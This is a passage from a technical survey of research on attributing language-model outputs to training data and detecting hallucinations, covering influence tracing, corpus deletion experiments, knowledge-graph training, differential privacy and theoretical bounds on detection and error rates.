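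Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, scored 0.78 without using the model. The best gradient-based method scored 0.62, and a method that compares the model's internal representations of the texts scored 0.64.

On made-up facts about numbered entities, the order changed, with the gradient method scoring 1.00 and BM25 scoring 0.88. These facts could only have come from the training sentences, and the names often appeared in a different form in the questions, such as with Roman instead of Arabic numerals, which makes keyword matching harder.

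Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key for the real facts is incomplete. A model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu, but the key mostly lists sentences that state the fact directly.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked at a far larger scale. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on the English part of C4, which has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, and built a gradient method called TrackStar that scores every passage. Even with each gradient compressed to 65,536 numbers, the index takes up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also divides each gradient by its overall size, because long, irrelevant passages would otherwise dominate the results.

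The researchers traced 5,415 facts, using prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Another model judged whether each passage a method found states the fact. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on the passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table shows the results for C4, with the last column averaged over the top ten passages.

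| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar without the Hessian correction | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

TrackStar also scored higher than the earlier gradient methods in a test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences (0.365, compared with 0.300 or less). But keyword search was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. In the Wikipedia test, the sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

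Chang and colleagues conclude that the text that supports a claim is often not the text that most affects whether the model makes it. In one of their examples, the model correctly completed a prompt with Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died. The passage TrackStar ranked highest is about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have recognised an Ethiopian first name and given the country's capital. If so, the answer was an educated guess, even if some page in C4 reports where Shumye died.

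The size of the gap is less certain, because an extra training step is not the same as removal. If the model had already learned a fact from the sentences that state it, training on them again would change little, so the test would understate their influence. The test also slightly favours TrackStar, since both depend on the gradients of the finished model.

The gap was smaller for better models. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and followed each through training. TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often for larger models and later in training. They suggest that more capable models rely more on such passages, which is plausible, but gradients from a better model may also be easier to trace. Their largest model answered only 32% of the full set of questions correctly, so it is hard to say how far the trend continues in current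 models.

They also traced 1,592 wrong answers from the model. For 28.5% of these, TrackStar found a passage stating the model's answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" instead of "comedian" for Ricky Gervais. For most of the rest, it found passages that matched part of the question or answer. We would expect this if the model had been guessing, but TrackStar misses many supporting passages, so some of these answers may have had support elsewhere in C4.

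### Why common facts are hard to trace

Part of the gap seems to come from the estimates themselves. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and varied how many documents taught each fact. A gradient method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when there was only one per fact, but found less than 10% of the documents when there were 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%, while BM25 did well throughout.

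They attribute much of the problem to the way these methods score a document. Only a few tokens express the fact, but the usual score averages over all the tokens in the document. The loss makes this worse, because its gradient for a token with predicted probability *p* contains the factor 1 − *p*. If the model has learned the fact well enough to give the key word a probability of 0.99, this factor is only 0.01, so the word that best expresses the fact can contribute least to the score.

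Removing this factor and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method, with TrackStar gaining the least. Yu and colleagues then tested the change on FTRACE's real facts by deleting the top-ranked documents together and retraining. Deleting the documents chosen by the original TRAK lowered accuracy by 8%, compared with 40% for those chosen without the factor. This is good evidence that the older scores missed documents that had taught the model, at least in this kind of additional training.

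### Deleting the supporting sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues came close to carrying out the thought experiment. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together at least ten times. To count as knowing a fact, the model had to rank the right answer above several others, usually dozens, in three wordings of the question. For each fact it knew, they deleted every sentence that mentions both names, along with sentences that mention just one of them if that name is fairly rare. Then they trained a new model on what was left.

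Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. In the same experiment on another corpus, it fell by 3.7 points. By contrast, deleting sentences that contain words like "anymore" in their normal grammatical setting reduced a model's accuracy on that point of grammar from 86% to 54%, where guessing would score 50%.

Factual accuracy fell only slightly overall, but the second model got 261 of the roughly 660 questions that the first had answered correctly wrong, a loss of about 40%. It offset some of these losses by correctly answering questions the first model had missed, partly because the deletions had weakened some of the wrong options. Some of the losses may be due to chance differences between the two training runs, since Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

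Some facts survived the deletion for reasons other than luck. It could miss a fact spread over two sentences, or one that uses an unusual form of a name. A model can also narrow down the answer from general patterns, as with Alemayehu Shumye. The influence scores fit this explanation. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% mention only one of the two names and 19% mention both. Sindlinger and colleagues note that sentences with one name are far more common, and these small models may depend on such clues more than large ones do.

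Some developers want to build tracing into the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, which they say can link any group of generated tokens to training data. But their summary describes retrieving *similar* training data, which can support a claim without having produced it.

### Completing text that was removed from the corpus

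A model can also produce a passage word for word when its corpus doesn't contain that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed this with a removal experiment:

1. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and kept the cases in which it wrote the other 25 exactly. There were 151,598.
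3. They deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.
4. They gave the new model the same openings.

When they deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens, the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they removed any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence, the completion rate fell to about 1%, or roughly 1,500 sequences. Models of other sizes, up to 2.8 billion weights, gave similar results.

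Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text resembling a random few of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one. A famous quotation may appear on many pages, and a filter for exact matches misses any copy with one different word or punctuation mark. Under the strictest filtering rule, the surviving sequences were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that text before. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had composed a long passage from nothing.

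Deletion left the model's output unchanged for both the removed quotations and the cloud-computing title, but for different reasons. The model had learned the quotations from other copies, while it could guess the title because the title's parts are common and fit together. Telling whether an unchanged answer was a guess requires checking what remains in the corpus.

This experiment also shows that when an exact search finds nothing, the model may still not have invented the text. By the usual technical definition, a text counts as part of the training data only if it shares a run of *n* tokens with some document, and the result depends on the choice of *n*. Liu and colleagues could even make models reproduce a new text by training them on altered versions that shared no long run with it. (The figure of 40% probably doesn't apply to ordinary claims, because they chose sequences that the first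 model could already recite, and such text tends to have many copies.)

A looser search would find the near-copies, but it would also match some invented text to real text. In their search, Liu and colleagues counted text as a near-copy if it was fewer than 20 edits from the original. By that rule, the invented title about privacy-preserving access control would count as a near-copy of the real one about grid computing.

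## Detection when the whole training set is known

A real corpus is hard to search in large part because the same fact appears in many wordings, documents disagree, and one title can nearly match another. Researchers can avoid these problems by training a model on a list of facts in a fixed format, then looking up each of its answers in the list.

### Training on a knowledge graph

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models from scratch using only facts from Google's Knowledge Graph. Each fact in this database is a triplet of subject, predicate and object, such as (*Pride and Prejudice*, author, Jane Austen). To test a model, they gave it a subject and a predicate and let it write the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the training set contained no triplet with that subject, predicate and object.

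When an ordinary model gives a wrong answer, outsiders can't tell whether the fact was missing from its training data, the fact was there but the model didn't memorise it, or the model memorised a falsehood. In this experiment, the training set contains the right answers and no wrong ones, so a wrong answer to a question from the set means the model didn't memorise the fact. Ravichander and colleagues call this a Type A error.

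The researchers also held back some triplets to test the models on questions they had not trained on. They held back whole subjects instead of single facts because a model trained on someone's date of birth can work out their age, and it would be unfair to label a correct deduction as a hallucination. Even with a tidy database, they had to consider claims that follow from the data.

The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion weights. The smaller training set contained about 6.5 million triplets and the larger one ten times as many. Some models went through the data once and others up to 200 times. Several patterns emerged:

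- On a training set of fixed size, larger models and longer training led to fewer hallucinations. The best result on the smaller set was still about 5%, on facts the model had seen up to 200 times.
- Getting close to the lowest rate for a given model took at least 20 passes through the data, whereas developers normally make one or a few.
- The larger training set led to *more* hallucinations in models of the same size, because every extra triplet was another fact to memorise.
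- Bringing the rate down to 5% took a model about ten times larger than the usual formula for efficient training recommends.

Always choosing the most likely token, instead of sampling, cut the hallucination rate from 5% to about 1.5%. But the model also gave fewer of the right answers to questions that have several, such as the tracks on an album, so a lower hallucination rate can simply mean that the model is making fewer claims.

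On the held-back subjects, no model had a hallucination rate below 50%, and after many passes the rate began to rise again. The training set has no answers to these questions, so Hron and colleagues must have compared the models' answers with the held-back triplets. This second rate therefore measures whether the answers are true. The best models were right up to half the time about facts that weren't in their training set, presumably because some objects are easy to guess.

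### Detectors trained on exact labels

Checking an answer against the list of training triplets detects hallucinations perfectly. Hron and colleagues tested how well detectors could do without the list. They had each model answer every training question five times and used the list to label the answers. They trained detectors on 90% of the labelled answers and kept the rest for tuning and testing. Some detectors were a small added layer that takes the model's internal state as input. Others were a full copy of the model, retrained to classify answers, and these generally did better.

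Detectors were more accurate on larger models, but accuracy is a poor measure when hallucinations are rare. If a model hallucinates 5% of the time, a detector that approves every answer is 95% accurate. Hron and colleagues therefore used precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, and recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. They plotted precision against recall at every possible cut-off and measured the area under the curve. By this measure, detectors did worst on the largest and longest-trained models, and the researchers conclude that a better model's hallucinations are harder to detect.

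That conclusion is less secure than it looks because the area depends on how often the model hallucinates, although they write that it does not. A detector that flags answers at random has a precision equal to the hallucination rate, so its area is about 0.5 for a model that hallucinates half the time and 0.05 for one that does so 5% of the time. The table shows the same effect for a hypothetical detector that always flags 80% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers.

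| Hallucination rate | Hallucinations flagged, per 1,000 answers | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The detector recognises errors equally well in both rows. At least part of the decline in the study could have the same cause, though a strong model's remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Either way, most warnings about a good model would be false alarms. Most flags were also false alarms when Xu and colleagues checked published papers.

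These detectors also depend on the training set, even though they don't use it to judge an answer. Each was trained for one particular model, using labels that came from the list. Nobody outside OpenAI could produce such labels for GPT-5.

### Controlled facts in ordinary prose

Ramesh and colleagues, whose annotators rated truth and support separately, kept ordinary prose and controlled which articles a model had seen. Their subject is differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example has much effect on the finished model. During training, the software limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. A number called ε sets the strength of the guarantee. For any possible result of training,

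Pr(result with the example) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it) + a tiny allowance

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. A smaller ε means more noise and stricter privacy.

The experiment started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights whose pretraining data is public and contains nothing from after 2020. The model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles created after that date, 231 about science and 124 about AI, mixed with 20,000 others. It then wrote an article for each title. Software split the generated text into claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that the software judged to be supported.

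| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Noise removed much of what fine-tuning had added, as we would expect if the model could no longer learn from single articles. The differences are small, and the difference between no noise and ε = 16 on the AI articles was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged by topic.

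The first row is more informative here. Before fine-tuning, GPT-J could not have had information about most of the AI products in these articles, yet the checker found support for a third of its claims about them. Some of those claims may draw on older information, since a few of the articles cover things that existed before 2020, and the checker makes mistakes. Even so, the result suggests that in long, loosely worded answers, far more fabricated claims could pass a fact-check than the 5% assumed in the earlier example.

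These labels were inexact even though the training data was controlled. Another language model judged the claims, and it agreed only weakly to moderately with human annotators on whether claims were supported (kappa between 0.23 and 0.49). It also compared each claim with a single article, although under the study's definition a claim is grounded if it appears anywhere in the training data.

The noisy models also tended to make the same false claims repeatedly. A consistency check would be likely to pass such claims.

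Ramesh and colleagues also tested VaultGemma, a Google model pretrained with differential privacy. Its training data probably included the science articles, but only 39.5% of its claims about them had support. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019 before the articles existed, scored 39.1%. On the AI articles, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 XL scored 27.7%. The two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the science result shows that we may learn little about a model's answers from knowing that an article was in its training data.

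A smaller experiment used invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, which a model could learn only from the training text. The researchers trained GPT-2 on thirty of these facts for 15 passes through the data, repeating each fact between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none.

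This experiment controls exactly how often a model sees each fact. But it used only five facts at each frequency and measured the probability of the right answer, which doesn't show what the model would write instead.

### Why the results may not carry over to web text

When the training set is a known list of triplets, a lookup finds every grounded answer and never finds a fabricated one, so both of its error rates are zero. An outsider who checks answers with a web search can't estimate either rate. Researchers with a known training set can also change one thing at a time, such as the number of repetitions, and measure the effect on the hallucination rate.

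The same features that make the labels exact make the data unlike the web. Each triplet appears once per pass, in one wording, while a well-known fact appears on the web in thousands of sentences. This probably explains why more data made the knowledge-graph models worse, whereas more web text also repeats facts already in the training data. Unlike the web, the graph doesn't contain myths alongside their refutations. The study also deals mainly with facts that appeared in training but that the model failed to recall, and Hron and colleagues caution that some of their conclusions may not apply to other kinds of hallucination.

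The models were small and had no post-training, so they hadn't been trained to decline questions. The researchers expect the general patterns to hold for larger models but can't rule out that new abilities would change the results for unseen facts.

Answers from current commercial models can also be labelled exactly if they are checked against a fully known world instead of the training data. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) ask models about chess positions, simulated rooms and computer file systems that the models observe while they work. Each answer is compared with the full state of that world, which the software tracks.

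### When a detector can succeed

Experiments like these can show that particular detectors work badly, but not that a better one is impossible. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked under what conditions any detector could succeed. They describe the problem as a game.

A *world* is a set of true statements. The detector has a finite or infinite numbered list of possible worlds, one of which is real. At each step, an adversary shows the detector one true statement. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but must eventually show every true one. The detector can check whether a statement belongs to any given world on its list and whether the model would ever produce it, but can't check whether it is true.

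After each step, the detector outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. A model counts as hallucinating if anything it can produce is false. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if, from some step onwards, its verdict is always right. It doesn't have to identify that step.

The theorem is that a detector can succeed for every world on the list, every model and every order of examples if and only if the list is *identifiable in the limit*, an idea from Mark Gold's 1967 work. A list is identifiable if a learner that sees the same true statements can eventually name the real world and then never change its answer.

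In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which lists have this property. Each world *L* needs a tell-tale, a finite set *T* of its statements such that

no world on the list contains all of T and is also a proper subset of L

Once the learner has seen all of *T*, it can guess *L* without the risk that the truth is some smaller world inside it. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) compares the tell-tale to a "finger-print" and adds that the learner also needs a way to compute it. Many simple lists fail the test, including the list of all regular languages, which are text patterns that ordinary search software can match.

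The proof shows how to turn a method for identifying the real world into a method for detecting hallucinations, and vice versa. If a learner can identify the real world, a detector can check more and more of the model's possible outputs against the learner's current guess. Once the guess is right, the detector will eventually find any false output.

Conversely, suppose we have a working detector. We can treat each candidate world on the list as the output of a model. As more true statements are shown, they will eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector will eventually reject any candidate that contains a false one. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests will therefore eventually be the real world.

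### A list of worlds that defeats every detector

Suppose each positive whole number stands for the claim that a magazine has published an issue with that number. In the possible worlds {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, the magazine closes after some issue. In one more possible world, it never closes and every claim is true. The model outputs every claim, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where the magazine never closes.

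An adversary can make any detector change its verdict endlessly:

| Stage | The adversary shows | World if this continued forever | Verdict the detector must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, … | {1} | Hallucinates |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, … | All positive whole numbers | Does not hallucinate |
| 3 | the last number, *m*, again and again | {1, …, *m*} | Hallucinates |
| 4 | *m* + 1, *m* + 2, … | All positive whole numbers | Does not hallucinate |

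The adversary starts a new stage as soon as the detector gives the verdict in the last column. After stage 4, the adversary goes back to repeating the latest number. The detector must eventually give each verdict. If it never gave the stage 3 verdict, for example, the adversary could repeat *m* forever, the real world would be {1, …, *m*}, and the detector would be wrong forever.

So the stages never end. Over time, the adversary shows every positive whole number, which means that the magazine never closes and all the model's claims are true. The detector should have settled on "does not hallucinate", but it returns to "hallucinates" infinitely often. (The adversary doesn't need to react to the detector as it goes. The detector is a fixed procedure, so the adversary can work out the whole sequence beforehand.)

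A detector in this position can't distinguish a magazine that has closed from one whose next issue is late. In Angluin's terms, the endless world has no tell-tale, because any finite set of issues has a highest number *m* and the smaller world {1, …, *m*} contains them all. Removing the endless world from the list solves the problem, because the highest number seen so far will eventually be the last issue.

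Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, and write that no detector exists for it. This appears to be a mistake, because the smallest number in each world is the one that defines it (6 for the multiples of 6), so the smallest number seen so far eventually identifies the world. The mistake does not affect their proof.

### Adding statements labelled as false

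Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every list of worlds that can be numbered if the adversary has to show every possible statement, each with a correct label of true or false. The detector starts with the verdict that the model doesn't hallucinate. Whenever a statement labeled "false" arrives, the detector checks whether the model would produce it. If so, the detector announces that the model hallucinates and never changes that verdict.

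The detector changes its verdict at most once. If the magazine closed after issue 5, the claim that issue 6 exists will eventually arrive with the label "false", and the detector will then identify the hallucination. If the magazine never closes, no such label arrives, and the detector's initial verdict that the model does not hallucinate is correct.

However, a detector that has found no hallucinations so far can never rule them out, because the next label might reveal one.

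Karbasi and colleagues read this result as support for training models and detectors with human feedback. The argument seems to point in the right direction, since a detector given only true statements has no direct evidence that anything is false. But the proof relies on a complete and error-free supply of labels, which no team of annotators could provide. The paper leaves open how many labels a detector needs in practice and what happens when some are wrong.

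### How the theorem relates to searching a corpus

The theorem is about truth. Its worlds are sets of true statements, and the detector sees only true examples, whereas a real corpus repeats myths and errors. The theorem therefore doesn't show that someone with the training data can't detect *ungrounded* claims.

The magazine example suggests why grounding can be easier. The detector fails because the list of true statements never ends, so a missing issue may always turn up later. A training corpus does end. If we count a claim as grounded only when its exact words appear in the corpus, we can search to the end and get a final answer, as Hron and colleagues could with their triplets. (If grounding also covers whatever follows from the text, the difficulties with paraphrase and inference return.)

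A reader with only a search engine is closer to the detector's position. Each page that supports a claim is a positive example, but no search can list everything missing from the training data.

The theorem's verdict is also of limited use because it applies to everything the model could ever produce. A single false statement among billions makes the correct verdict "hallucinates", which we already know is true of any current language model. It would be more useful to know which statements are false, but the theorem doesn't directly address that.

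"Impossible" here also means only that no single detector works for every world on the list, even with unlimited time. A detector could still be right about most of the worlds that matter, or right most of the time. Karbasi and colleagues argue that real detection should be harder than their game, since they assume clean data and unlimited computing power. Those assumptions do make the task easier, but they also require that the detector never fail, which no user would require.

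### Errors predicted by facts seen once

The detection theorem doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong, but in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the training data. This minimum applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from patterns.

The minimum depends on the *singleton rate*. For *N* training examples, each giving one person's birthday,

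singleton rate = number of people who appear in exactly one example / N

Suppose there are ten examples. Six give Albert Einstein's birthday, two give Marie Curie's, and two other people appear once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. (Half of the four people appear only once, but the formula divides by the number of examples.)

The rate matters because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a random sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is about 20%.

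In the same way, a singleton rate of 20% suggests that about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people who are missing from the training data. If the model names a date for one of them, it has about one chance in 365 of being right. The facts seen once indicate how many facts the training data lacks, but the model need not get them wrong, since it could memorise them all.

With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

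error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The correction for *N* is large unless there are a great many examples. This is the minimum for a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero:

| Birthday examples (*N*) | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
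| 10,000 | none (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

The simple version of the rule, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors, is therefore an approximation for very large samples. It is a good approximation for such samples because Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure whose error rate is hardly higher than the singleton rate.

If everything in the training data is true, a false answer can't have any support in the data, so the same minimum hallucination rate applies when we define a hallucination as an ungrounded claim. Real models will probably do worse, since real data contains errors for them to copy.

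### How a model can escape the bound

The bound applies mainly to base models, which have only been pretrained, because of its last term, δ. To calculate δ, we take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*W*, then find the difference between how often the model produces these answers and how often they occur in the training distribution. This is like checking a weather forecaster by comparing the predicted chance of rain with how often it rained.

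Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the model gave this group too much or too little total probability, moving some probability out of or into the group would lower the loss. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, but it would have a large δ unless the answers in the training data were also "I don't know".

Post-training can break this link. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI measurement showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. They also point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". They think models keep guessing largely because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They propose that tests state a penalty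 for wrong answers in their instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

Poor calibration doesn't always reduce errors, as Ramesh and colleagues found with a very simple model. Each fact consisted of a person, a food and a place. They declared 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations true and trained the model on 200 examples drawn from these. The model chose each word based only on the word before it. If its training examples included "Ana rice Lima" and "Ben rice Oslo", it could therefore produce "Ana rice Oslo", much as a larger model could assemble the cloud-computing title from two real ones.

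When the researchers repeated some of the training facts to make the model overconfident about them, hallucinations fell modestly, though not steadily. Random noise also worsened the model's calibration, but it increased hallucinations because it gave probability to combinations the model had never seen. The researchers counted any of the 2,000 true combinations as correct, so a recombination that happened to be true was not counted as a hallucination, even if it was missing from the training sample.

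### Why outsiders cannot count the singletons

Calculating the singleton rate requires the training data. The developer of a closed model could count how many people's birthdays appear exactly once, but a reader can't. A web search doesn't help, because the number of pages that mention a birthday today is not the number in the training data. An open corpus is a poor substitute because, although the same facts tend to be common in different corpora, a fact that appears once in one could easily appear three times in another, or not at all.

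Counting singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, would be difficult even for the developer. The proof assumes that each fact has only one wording, but a real birthday may appear as a date in one document and as "the day after Christmas" in another. A program that missed the second wording would wrongly count the fact as a singleton and overestimate the minimum error rate.

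Even an accurate count would give only a rate for a whole class of claims. A reader would still need to search the corpus for a particular person to find out whether the model had any basis for the birthday it gave.
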